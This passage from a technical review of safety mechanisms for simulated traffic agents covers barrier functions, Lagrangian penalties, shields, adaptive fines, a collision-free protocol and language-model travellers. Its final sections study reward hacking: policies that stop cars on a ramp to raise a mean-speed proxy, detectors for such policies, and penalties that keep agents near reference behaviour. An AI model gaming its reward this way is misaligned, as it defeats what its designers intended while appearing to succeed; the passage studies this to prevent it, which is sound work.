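The method is quick and easy to inspect, but its last row does not follow from the formula. When the ego vehicle is boxed in and no action restores all the distances, the program keeps the current speed and treats this as safe. If the car in front then brakes hard, keeping that speed leads to a collision. The formula also assumes that the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, but the "slower" action only reduces its target speed by a fixed amount.

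Both weaknesses matter most when another car cuts in, as in the tests with forced lane changes described earlier.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a number h that is positive while a constraint holds with room to spare, zero at its boundary and negative when it is broken. The layer allows only actions for which

dh/dt + κh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and κ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large, so the car may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of approach shrinks with it, and at h = 0 the car may not go any further. More general versions replace κh with another increasing function of h.

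Take a car in a single lane that must stay at least T seconds behind the car in front. If the gap is s, the car's own speed v and the speed of the car in front v_f, then h = s − Tv. The gap changes at the rate v_f − v, and the speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a, so dh/dt = v_f − v − Ta. Substituting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration the layer allows:

a ≤ (v_f − v + κh)/T

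With v = 20 m/s, v_f = 15 m/s, T = 1.5 s and κ = 0.5 per second, the limit tightens as the gap closes:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 35 m | 5 m | −1.7 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | −3.3 m/s² |

The layer barely restricts the policy at 50 m, but at 35 m it requires braking at 1.7 m/s² or harder. A smaller κ makes the layer intervene earlier and more gently.

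If the car starts with h ≥ 0 and always satisfies the inequality, h can never become negative. But this requires that an action satisfying the inequality is always available. If another car travelling at 5 m/s cuts in 30 m ahead, the acceleration limit is (5 − 20)/1.5 = −10 m/s², which requires harder braking than most cars can manage. If it cuts in 20 m ahead, h starts at −10 m and the guarantee does not apply. Steady braking would prevent a crash in both cases, at 3.75 m/s² in the first and 5.6 m/s² in the second, but the layer would still need a rule for what to do when no available action satisfies the inequality.

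*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) used barrier functions to control 15 to 40 cars at once in the MetaDrive simulator. In each car, a high-level network selects a manoeuvre. A small optimisation program then calculates the control action that minimises its objective function while satisfying the barrier-function inequalities for the surrounding cars and the road edge. A second network learns the program's settings, which affect how the car drives. The program enforces the constraints, so the car does not have to learn to respect them.

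A trip counted as a success if the car reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The table compares the barrier method with the most successful of four learning methods without barriers. The last two columns show tests in which Ahmad and colleagues removed a part of their own system.

| Layout | Best method without barriers | Barrier method | Barriers kept, manoeuvres chosen at random | Barriers replaced by an ordinary controller |
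|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 48% | 99% | 94% | 0% |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The improvement over the other methods is large in every layout, but the last column probably overstates the barriers' contribution. Other methods without barriers succeeded in up to 85% of trips, so a rate of zero suggests that the replacement controller was a poor driver for other reasons too. The column with random manoeuvres is more informative because it shows that a car with barriers still needs a policy that gets it to its destination. Although the barriers could still stop dangerous moves in this test, about a third of the trips through the roundabout and bottleneck failed.

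### Penalties that adapt during training

Ahmad and colleagues also tried to improve the other methods by raising their penalties for unsafe driving. At the bottleneck, one method succeeded in 9% of trips with the original penalty, 58% with five times the penalty and 18% with ten times. Another method's success rate fell from 75% to 72% and then 66%. No single setting worked for all the methods, which is a good reason to let the training process adjust the penalty.

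*Lagrangian methods*, the weighted-cost methods mentioned earlier, do this. The policy maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round of training the program updates the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (average cost − budget), but never below zero

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. For example, with a budget of 25, λ = 1 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises λ to 1.15. The net value of a risky overtaking manoeuvre that adds 11 to the reward and 10 to the expected cost then falls from 11 − 10 = 1 to 11 − 11.5 = −0.5, so the policy learns to avoid it. But if the average cost then falls to 15, λ drops to 1.05 and the manoeuvre's net value rises to 0.5. The weight and the policy can oscillate in this way for a long time.

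Even if training converges to a policy that keeps the average cost within the budget, no safety layer intervenes when that policy makes a mistake.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out a problem with training a policy only on penalties that follow dangerous actions. A policy that stops taking those actions receives no more penalties and could lose what it has learned, so it has to keep making dangerous mistakes to retain it.

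Their solution assigns a cost before the violation occurs. In its simplest form, the *safety index* for a nearby car is the minimum distance minus the actual distance, plus a constant times the closing speed. With a minimum distance of 5 m and a constant of 1 s, a car 12 m away that is closing at 8 m/s has an index of 5 − 12 + 8 = 1. The positive index is a warning, even though the car is still 7 m beyond the minimum distance. The policy must then choose an action that lowers the index. If the index is negative, the action must keep it negative.

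Ma and colleagues also replace the single λ with a network that sets a weight for each state, because an average over all states would let safe moments offset dangerous ones. A policy that satisfies the constraint in every state will cause no violations if it starts in a safe state and an action that lowers the index always exists. This holds only after training has converged, and Ma and colleagues saw violations early in training.

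Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to get early warning of danger from images of the simulated scene. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, to compare the images with descriptions of good and dangerous driving. The policy earned a small bonus when the scene matched good driving, and a match with dangerous driving was supposed to raise λ. They compared this with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with an adaptive weight, and gave both a cost budget of 25 per run. They counted any run with a cost above 100 as a catastrophe.

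| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, with image scores | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (light traffic, small map) | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 |
| Hard (dense traffic, large map) | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 |

On the hard setting, the catastrophe rate fell in nine of ten pairs of training runs, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 3.2 to 21.8 points. The size of the reduction is uncertain, since the rate changed by 8.2 points when Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same configuration. They could not explain the increase on the easy setting, where they had only three training runs per method.

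The image scores do not seem to have worked as a warning. Removing their contribution to λ would have changed the weight by less than 0.0004 in any run. On a separate race track, the scores did not rise during the 40 steps before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this on MetaDrive, so the cause of the improvement there is unknown.

The catastrophe rates also show that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its cost budget of 25. Its cost was above 100 in 31.6% of runs, so its average cost was above 31.6, even if every other run had zero cost. By the same reasoning, at least four of the six results in the table exceed the budget.

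### Why violations remain

Ma and colleagues tested their method on a left turn in SUMO, at a junction modelled on a real one. The cost rate settled at about 0.5% instead of zero. After watching the simulations, they attributed the remaining violations to flaws in SUMO, because other cars occasionally drove into the ego vehicle after it had stopped. Changing SUMO's setting for how cautiously its drivers behave did not help.

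This explanation is plausible, since SUMO's drivers follow simple rules and may not react properly to a car that has stopped across their path. But the policy may still be partly at fault, because stopping in the middle of a junction is dangerous on a real road too, and a better policy might have waited before the turn. The case also violates the method's assumption that some action can always reduce the danger, since a stationary car may have nowhere to go when another approaches. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by repeating the test with different background drivers and recording where the ego vehicle was standing when it was hit.

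A safety layer can also fail because its model of the road or the car is inaccurate. Cano Córdoba's shielded car occasionally entered a state for which the shield had no safe action, because the model rounded positions and speeds. The car never broke the specification in these states, but this was partly luck, because the shield's behaviour in them is undefined. Ahmad and colleagues calculate their limits with an approximate model of the vehicle. When they narrowed the lanes from 3.5 m to 3.25 m, the success rate at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%, and some cars hit the edge of the road despite a constraint against it.

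Time steps are another source of error, because the proof for barrier functions requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but the program checks it only once per step. In Ahmad and colleagues' simulations, a step lasts 0.2 s, during which the gap between two cars closing at 15 m/s shrinks by 3 m.

Errors in carrying out an action have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the shield was designed for braking of 2 m/s², which stops the car in 25 m. If the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², the car needs 31 m. Designers can protect against this by assuming weaker brakes than the car has, as Cano Córdoba did, but the car then brakes earlier in every encounter. Sensor errors require the same kind of margin. Ma and colleagues added random errors, with a standard deviation of up to 20 cm, to the positions of other cars, and report that the constraint still held.

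Different causes of a violation need different remedies. If a safe action existed and the layer failed to choose it, the layer has a fault. If the layer's inequality had no solution, the car was already in danger, and engineers need to examine what it did a few seconds earlier. For every violation, a study could record whether a safe action existed, whether the inequality had a solution, and who was responsible under a rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

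### Does the car simply stand still?

A safety layer can also lower the violation rate by keeping the car from driving, and this may have happened in Tetteh and Fleming's study. On the hard setting, 28.6% of the runs with image scores had no cost but also almost no reward, compared with 5.2% of the PPO-Lagrangian runs. Without these runs, the catastrophe rates are 27.2% with image scores and 33.3% with PPO-Lagrangian, and the difference shrinks from 12.2 points to about 6. This suggests that inactivity could account for around half of the improvement, but the check is rough because some of the excluded runs may have been difficult scenes in which waiting was right.

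The average reward would not have revealed the problem. It improved from −653 to −468 with the image scores because an idle car avoids the reward's penalties for unsafe driving.

On the race track, no policy completed even the first of seven stages in 1,000 test runs. Across the six groups of policies, average cost rose with distance travelled (correlation 0.98), so a car that stayed parked would probably have had the lowest cost. Distance did not explain all of the variation, since four of the groups travelled similar distances but their average costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

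Ahmad and colleagues' results are much less open to this objection, because a car counts as a success only if it arrives. They also measured how long the trips took. Because a car that crashes leaves the simulation early and lowers the average time, they divided the average by the success rate. At the tollgate, this correction raised the average from about 207 steps to 1,884 for the most successful method without barriers, and from 366 to 369 for the barrier method.

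The correction makes a method with frequent crashes look slow, but it can also hide a real loss of speed. Ahmad and colleagues write that their method was faster in all five layouts. At the roundabout, the version in the table above needed 403 steps even after the correction, while one of the methods without barriers needed 333. Only one of their four versions was faster than that, at 326 steps. The results would be easier to interpret if the paper reported the average time of the cars that arrived alongside the success rate.

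A stopped car is also not always safe, as Ma and colleagues' junction shows. A safety layer that relies on stopping should therefore be tested in traffic that reacts imperfectly, and the results should include rear-end collisions.

Most layers have a setting that controls how strict they are, such as κ in a barrier function, the threshold of a probabilistic shield or the budget in a Lagrangian method. Researchers can run each layer at several settings and plot violations against completed trips or travel time. A layer that has fewer violations than another at the same travel time is better at avoiding danger. If it has fewer only when its cars take longer or fail to arrive, a lower speed limit might have reduced violations just as much.

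## How are rules enforced across a whole road network?

A safety layer inside one car controls only that car, but a city has to deal with thousands of drivers at once. To keep cars off a street, it can close the street or fine everyone who drives through. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) uses this example to contrast *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible, with sanctions for breaking a *norm*, a rule that agents can break.

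A barrier stops every car, including an ambulance. With a fine, a driver with an urgent reason can still pass, but so can one rich enough to ignore the cost, and the fine works only if someone detects the violation. The choice between them also affects what a study can measure. If a rule makes violations impossible, their absence doesn't show that the rule does any good, so researchers have to measure its effect on traffic instead.

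### Traffic lights with a shield

A traffic-light controller that suits normal traffic may do badly when an accident sends cars down another road. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) adds a shield to the controller of a single junction. This shield balances two penalties, whereas the shields described earlier block dangerous actions.

A program calculates when the shield should overrule the controller to keep the sum of two penalties as low as possible on average in the long run. The first penalty is for unbalanced queues, and equals the difference between the longest queue on the north–south road and the longest on the east–west road. If 2 cars are waiting to the north, 1 to the south, 9 to the east and 4 to the west, this penalty is 9 − 2 = 7. The second is a fixed penalty for overruling the controller.

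For this, the program needs a model of how the queues will change and what the controller will do next. It keeps correcting the model while the traffic is running:

1. After each step, it multiplies its old counts for that combination of queues and command by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count for what has just happened. Each count divided by the total gives a probability.
2. The model distinguishes queues only up to a limit, at first three cars per road, and treats longer queues as if they had three cars. If longer queues appear, the program raises the limit.
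3. Every 500 seconds, after a start-up period, it calculates a new shield from the corrected model and replaces the old one.

In the main test, λ was 0.3, which gives the latest observation about 70% of the weight after many observations. The model therefore adapts quickly, but its estimates can fluctuate. Pranger and colleagues report that other values of λ made little difference to waiting times.

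Pranger and colleagues tested the shield in SUMO on a crossing of four roads, where the controller gave each direction 20 seconds in turn. Traffic was even for the first 500 seconds. After that, 65% of arriving cars came along the east-to-west road, and the fixed timing could no longer handle the traffic. They tried shields with penalties of 5, 7 and 9 for overruling the controller, and report that all three cut the total waiting time "by orders of magnitude".

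The shields with higher penalties for overruling the controller took longer to help because of the limit on queue length. With a limit of three cars, the penalty for unbalanced queues was at most 3 per step, even if 20 cars were waiting, so overruling the controller was seldom worth a penalty of 9. By the end of the run, the limit for the busiest road had risen to between 11 and 13 cars, and all three shields performed equally well.

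In a second test, on part of the Helsinki road network, Pranger and colleagues blocked a section of highway for 5,000 seconds, which sent cars onto smaller roads. The controller was optimised for the usual highway traffic, and adding shields at six junctions again reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. Each shield considers only its own junction, so a city could easily add more. But six junctions are too few to show whether neighbouring shields in a larger network might push queues onto each other's junctions.

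A third test replaced the number of waiting cars with the time buses had spent waiting. The buses then waited less, but traffic as a whole waited longer.

The shield can be updated frequently because it is quick to compute. With a limit of nine cars per queue, the new method computed a shield in 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an earlier method. The earlier method treats the controller as an opponent that might issue the worst possible command, while the new one assigns probabilities to the controller's commands. However, the new shield is designed for the controller's usual behaviour and may respond badly if that behaviour suddenly changes.

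The reported gains probably overstate what a shield would add to a better controller. A fixed 20-second timer can't respond to changes in traffic, so almost any correction based on queue length would help. Pranger and colleagues did not test controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, leaving that for later work. They measured waiting time, so their results show that a shield can keep traffic moving but not that it prevents crashes.

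### Fines that a program adjusts

To study fines, researchers need simulated drivers who can decide to break a rule. Baumfalk, Dastani and colleagues (2018), in *A SUMO Extension for Norm based Traffic Control Systems*, added such drivers to SUMO, along with a system that monitors traffic and penalizes violations. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a program that learns from the traffic how high to set the fines.

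The network is a two-lane ring road with 40 or 80 cars and sometimes an obstacle in the outer lane. All the cars are autonomous agents. One norm sets a speed limit of 3 or 8 m/s, and the other sets a minimum distance of 1 or 2 m to the car ahead. Each norm carries a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3 units for violations. The city's two goals are short lap times and few stationary cars.

There are four types of driver. Three like to drive at 15 m/s and keep only 0.5 m from the next car. The richest of these will pay a fine of up to 2 units for each norm they break, another type will pay 1, and the third nothing. The fourth type is cautious and drives slowly even when there is no fine. If all types are equally common, at most half of the drivers have a reason to break a norm when the fine is 1, a quarter when it is 2, and none when it is 3.

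The program uses a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Here, arrows lead from the traffic conditions to the norms and goals, and from the norms to the goals. The program works as follows:

1. It records the density of traffic, whether there is an obstacle, whether the cars obeyed each norm and whether the city met each goal.
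2. From these records, it estimates how likely the city is to meet both goals under each combination of conditions and compliance.
3. If the overall probability is below a target, it selects the traffic conditions in which the goals fail most often.
4. For those conditions, it works out whether more or fewer violations of each norm would help. Some versions also calculate how many more or fewer.
5. It uses the drivers' willingness to pay to find new fines that should produce this change, starting with those closest to the present ones.
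6. It introduces the new fines, collects new records and repeats the process until it reaches the target or has tried every combination.

Suppose that in dense traffic, cars break the distance norm in 60% of the records. The city meets both goals in 80% of the records where cars obey the norm and 40% of those where they break it. The overall success rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%, which is 14 points short of a 70% target. Cutting violations by one percentage point raises the success rate by 0.4 points, so violations have to fall by 35 points, to 25%. The program would choose a fine of 2 if there were equal numbers of the four types of driver.

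This calculation treats the violations as the cause of the failures, but the records show only that the two occur together. Cars may be too close together because of a jam, which a fine would not clear. The program measures the effect of each new fine, so it can correct such a mistake, but drivers are subject to the wrong fine until it does.

Dell'Anna and colleagues compared six versions of the program in twelve tests that varied the norms and the mix of drivers. They used two traffic conditions, light traffic with an obstacle and dense traffic without one. Each condition has 16 possible pairs of fines, so the two together have 256 combinations, and they started each version once from every combination. The table shows the average number of revisions the program needed in four of the tests. The last column gives the calculated average for a search that picks untried combinations at random.

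| Combinations that meet the target | Version that adjusts both norms jointly | Other five versions | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 256 | 12.2 | 20.6 to 52.3 | 63 |
| 4 of 256 | 8.0 | 10.4 to 36.6 | 50 |
| 6 of 256 | 12.4 | 5.5 to 16.5 | 36 |
| 84 of 256 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 2 |

The joint version calculates how far violations of both norms should change together. It clearly outperforms random search when very few combinations work, but does no better when a third of them do. Random search is also a fairly weak baseline, because a search that looked for good fines in each traffic condition separately might need far fewer attempts. In their 2019 study of a single norm, Dell'Anna and colleagues also found that their informed methods reached good fines faster than uninformed ones.

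### When drivers obey and the goal is still missed

The city's goals include short laps and moving traffic, and compliance can hinder both. If compliance were the only goal, the program would have nothing to learn, because a fine of 3 makes every driver want to obey.

Suppose the ring is 300 m long and the city wants every lap to take less than a minute. A lap takes 20 seconds at 15 m/s but 100 seconds at the 3 m/s speed limit. As the fine rises, more drivers obey the limit, so more laps miss the goal, and all of them miss it if every driver obeys.

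If most drivers obey the norms but the city misses its goals, one of the six versions looks for a norm that works better when drivers break it and lowers the fine for that norm. If it finds none, it raises the fines or leaves them unchanged, although the cause may then be something the norms don't cover.

Lowering fines makes sense for a norm meant only to improve traffic flow, but it is risky for one that protects people. Neither of the city's goals covers crashes. If traffic flows better when cars follow closely, the program may lower the fine for doing so. To prevent this, the city would have to make reducing crashes or near misses one of its goals, or exclude safety norms from the revision.

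The study's measure of lap times also makes some results look better than they are. The goal was for laps to take less than 2.5 times as long as on an empty ring with the same norms in force, so a strict speed limit slows the cars but also relaxes the goal. This may partly explain why the researchers could set the target success rate at 99% in five of the six tests with the 3 m/s limit, but never above 90% with the 8 m/s limit.

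The fines were lenient because the system fined a driver only once per lap for breaking a given norm. A driver could therefore pay one speeding fine and speed for the rest of the lap. The program also had perfect information about violations and correct estimates of what each type of driver would pay. A real city has neither, and drivers who learned how the system worked would have a reason to understate how much they were willing to pay.

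### A protocol that every car follows

If all cars run the same software, a designer can build the rules into the cars and do without fines. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, designed a protocol of this kind and proved that cars which follow it never collide. The cars move on a grid in discrete time steps. In each step:

1. Each car chooses the action it would like to take, using a ranked list of ten rules.
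2. The cars take turns from front to back, so a car knows what the one ahead is doing before it acts.
3. If a lane change conflicts with another car's plans, the car that has waited longest without making progress has priority. An ID number breaks ties.
4. No car may take an action that would leave it or another car unable to brake safely to a stop.

The last rule is necessary because cars can't stop instantly. A car at the top speed of three squares per step can cut its speed by only one each step, so it covers another three squares while braking. The proof works step by step. If all cars can stop safely at the start and no action takes this ability away, they can always stop safely and never collide.

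Cai and colleagues also tried to prove that every car eventually arrives, because a protocol that kept every car still would prevent collisions too. Their proof holds only in very light traffic. The number of cars on the whole network must be at least two below the number of squares in its smallest loop, not counting junctions. If that loop has 20 squares, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars, however large the city is. With more cars, a loop could fill up completely, leaving each car waiting for the one ahead.

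Cai and colleagues simulated a straight road, a grid of small city blocks and a grid of large ones, with 100 runs of 250 steps on each. No cars collided. The traffic was heavier than the proof covers, but the cars never blocked one another permanently. On average, 77% of cars reached their destinations on the straight road, 36% on the small blocks and 43% on the large ones. New cars kept entering and some had little time to arrive, so these low figures don't necessarily mean that the protocol is slow. Judging its speed would require the arrival rates under ordinary traffic rules on the same maps.

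The absence of collisions in the simulations adds little to the proof, because the simulations and the proof both assume that every car follows the protocol, messages between cars always get through, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The simulations mainly check that the program implements the protocol correctly.

A single human driver could break the guarantee by cutting in front of a car at full speed and braking hard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same weakness, but it at least determines who is at fault. For a city where automated cars share the road with human drivers, a more useful test would let 1%, 5% and 20% of the cars ignore the protocol and measure how quickly collisions increase.

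### Travellers and a toll manager that use language models

*AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16,822 people in MATSim, on a test network modelled on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. For 11,793 of them, a large language model chose the route and departure time of one trip each day. Another model acted as a road manager that could set tolls on days 20, 50 and 80 of a 100-day run.

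The travellers could choose from up to four routes and leave up to 90 minutes earlier or 30 minutes later than planned, in 15-minute steps. The manager could charge for at most 40 stretches of road, and the charges had to be finite and non-negative.

The 11,793 travellers made 1,179,300 decisions over the 100 days, and every final decision met these constraints. A completed run could contain only valid decisions, because the program checked each one before carrying it out. If a model gave an invalid answer, it got up to two more attempts, with feedback on what was wrong. If the answer was still invalid, the whole run stopped.

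The perfect score shows that validation worked and that the models produced acceptable answers often enough to finish the run. The number of decisions that needed repair (2,433, or about one in 485) is a better measure of the models' own reliability.

Validation does not check whether a decision is sensible. One traveller had to arrive by 9:00 and was eleven minutes late on day 59. It left at 5:56, the earliest time allowed, on each of the next two days, and on the first of them it arrived at 6:33, almost two and a half hours early. All of these choices were valid. The manager's tolls had no upper limit, so a charge of a million units on each of 40 roads would also have passed.

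### Valid decisions with harmful results

Xiao and colleagues ran five versions of the simulation. Averaged over the 100 days, the results were:

| Who chose the trips | Toll manager | Daily car time per person | Time per chosen trip | Late for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATSim's own rules | no | 44.3 min | 29.3 min | 20.0% |
| Formula with assumed preferences | no | 61.4 min | 53.2 min | 31.3% |
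| Language models | no | 35.5 min | 17.4 min | 5.6% |
| MATSim's own rules | yes | 45.2 min | 29.6 min | 20.4% |
| Language models | yes | 40.7 min | 16.3 min | 3.7% |

The chosen trips were 6.6% shorter in the version with language-model travellers and a manager than in the version without a manager. But those trips are only part of the day's traffic, and daily car time per person across the whole population was 14.6% higher. Measuring only the chosen trips would therefore have suggested an improvement.

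The table doesn't show that tolls caused either change. The two versions already differed before day 50, when the manager introduced its first toll, of 1.5 units on two stretches of road. Xiao and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The hundred days are not independent runs, because the travellers remember earlier days and adjust to them. More runs would be expensive, since the version with both kinds of agent needed about 2.4 million calls to language models.

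The low rate of lateness came with earlier departures, which the table leaves out. With the manager, travellers left home an average of 40 minutes earlier than originally planned, compared with 35 minutes without it. Xiao and colleagues caution that their results do not establish cause and effect, show that the behaviour is realistic, or prove that any version is generally better. They recommend that future safety experiments distinguish impossible actions that validation blocks from permitted actions that together cause harm. They also suggest adding deliberately disruptive agents and measuring the effects on congestion, payments and how travel burdens are distributed.

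Checking each decision separately can't prevent collective harm. Suppose 1,000 travellers an hour, each in their own car, can choose between two roads that can each carry 600 cars an hour. Either choice is valid for any traveller, but if they all choose the same road, its queue grows by 400 cars an hour while the other road is empty. To prevent this, the program would need a limit on the total for each road and a rule for who has to take the other one. It could give priority to those who have waited longest, as Cai and colleagues do for lane changes, or charge a toll and let travellers decide whether to pay.

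## What happens when simulated vehicles are given the wrong objective?

Most of the mechanisms described so far limit how an agent pursues its objective, but they offer little protection when the objective itself is wrong. For example, a shield against collisions would let a car stand still on an on-ramp forever.

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the reward as written while failing at what its designers wanted. The teams that stopped early on the CARLA Leaderboard exploited a score on purpose, but a learning agent can do the same without anyone intending it. The *proxy reward* is the reward as written, and the *true reward* is a number that captures what the designers wanted. In a simulation, researchers can define both, train an agent on the proxy and measure what happens to the true reward.

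### The car that never merged

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran this experiment on a highway merge in Flow, the framework that connects SUMO to reinforcement learning. The background cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. A trained policy set each automated car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

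The true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration. In the proxy, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with a seemingly similar measure, the mean speed of all cars. They trained policies with neural networks of different sizes. Under the smaller policies, the automated cars merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Under the larger ones, the automated cars stopped and never merged. Mean speed rose because the highway cars no longer had to make room, but the average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

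In an invented example, 20 cars all travel at 25 m/s. If one stops on the ramp and the other 19 speed up to 30 m/s, the mean speed rises to 19 × 30/20 = 28.5 m/s, so the proxy reward improves. If each trip is 1.5 km long, the change shortens 19 of the trips from 60 seconds to 50, but the stopped car never finishes its trip. Once that car has waited 250 seconds, the average trip time is back to 60 seconds, and it keeps rising for as long as the car is stopped.

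With these speeds, stopping one car raises the mean whenever more than five cars are on the highway. The experiment had far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, so the proxy rewarded the policy for stopping the cars on the ramp.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways a proxy can go wrong. It can have the *wrong weights*, for example by including both commute time and acceleration but penalising acceleration too little. It can measure the *wrong concept*, as when mean speed replaces commute time. Or it can have the *wrong scope*, as when a city measures speed only on its highways, which may push congestion onto local streets.

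They tested four faulty traffic rewards, using the merge and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The policy there controlled one to four cars among 10 to 20 simulated human drivers.

| Faulty reward | Kind of fault | Effect on the true reward as policies grew |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weights | No drop |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weights | Sudden drop |
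| Uses mean speed instead of commute time | Wrong concept | Sudden drop |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Sudden drop |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops *phase transitions* because the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively at a certain size. A developer who tested only small policies on the merge would have seen cars merging normally, with no gradual decline to warn them. Across traffic and three other settings (pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), five of nine faulty rewards lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly. Three of those four were the traffic rewards in the table, so the evidence for sudden change comes mainly from the traffic simulations.

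It is less clear why larger networks found the exploit. Pan and colleagues attribute it to greater "optimization power", which they define as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. But even a tiny network can represent a policy that always brakes, since its output is constant. With a larger network, training may have been more likely to find that stopping increases the proxy reward. In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network's size fixed and let the policy choose its acceleration in finer steps. The proxy reward stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell, which suggests that network size is not the only factor.

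### Can a detector find the bad policies?

On a real road, developers might not be able to measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore created a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without access to its true reward.

Their detectors let the unknown policy drive. Every ten steps, they compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would assign in the same situation. They then reduce the differences to a single score, either the average or the range over the run. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions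 are.

| Network and fault | Policies (problematic) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |

No detector worked well everywhere. A third detector, which averaged a different distance measure, gave almost the same results as the one in the first column of percentages. The samples are also very small. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to compare, so 81.0% means 17 correct pairs. For the same ten policies, Pan and colleagues report a best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.824 for all three detectors, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies as problematic.

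One of the researchers labeled the policies by comparing each one's true reward with that of the others. The benchmark leaves out ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where a developer cannot set aside the policies that are hard to judge.

The average-based detectors did worst on the fault that produced the stopped car, although anyone watching the simulation would notice it immediately. This is possibly because the detectors compare actions instead of outcomes. Once a car has stopped on a ramp beside dense traffic, the trusted policy might also wait for a moment, so the two policies can look alike at each step even though only one ever merges. An alarm for cars that stand still for more than a minute would probably catch the problem, but someone would have had to foresee this failure to add the alarm, and they could then have corrected the reward instead.

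### A penalty for unusual behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tried to prevent the failure during training. They observed that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. When people drive normally, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down only when an agent does something people rarely do, such as parking on an on-ramp.

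Their definition of reward hacking therefore depends on a *reference policy* that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes there. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, but it makes the choice of reference policy crucial. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the speed reward and the true reward on the merge, the only such case in their study, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. Both results can be right, because Pan and colleagues compared reward totals over whole runs by policies they were training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared single moments of ordinary driving.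 Whether mean speed counts as a proxy therefore depends on whose driving the researcher measures and over what period.

To keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

expected proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's driving, of

(how often the new policy is in this situation and takes this action) / (how often the reference policy does) − 1

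Suppose the car stands on the ramp 1% of the time under the reference policy, and consider only whether it is standing there. For a policy under which it stands there 2% of the time, √χ² is 0.10. For one under which it stands there half the time, √χ² is 4.9, so the penalty is 49 times as large. If the car never stood there under the reference policy, χ² would be infinite for any policy under which it sometimes did.

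The theory recommends λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The better the proxy tracks the true reward, the smaller the penalty needs to be. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, measured in standard deviations:

change in true reward ≥ (change in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

When r is 0.8 and χ² is 1.25, a rise of one standard deviation in the proxy reward means the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.12)/0.8 = 0.41 standard deviations. If the policy departs much further from the reference for the same proxy gain, the bound becomes negative and no longer guarantees that the true reward rises.

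A program can't calculate χ² directly for a traffic simulation, so it estimates it during training:

1. The new policy and the reference policy both drive, and the program records their situations and actions.
2. A second neural network learns to tell which policy each record came from. Its output provides an estimate of the ratio in the formula above.
3. The program subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward, which is largest where the new policy does things the reference policy rarely does.
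4. The new policy trains on the adjusted reward, and the cycle starts again.

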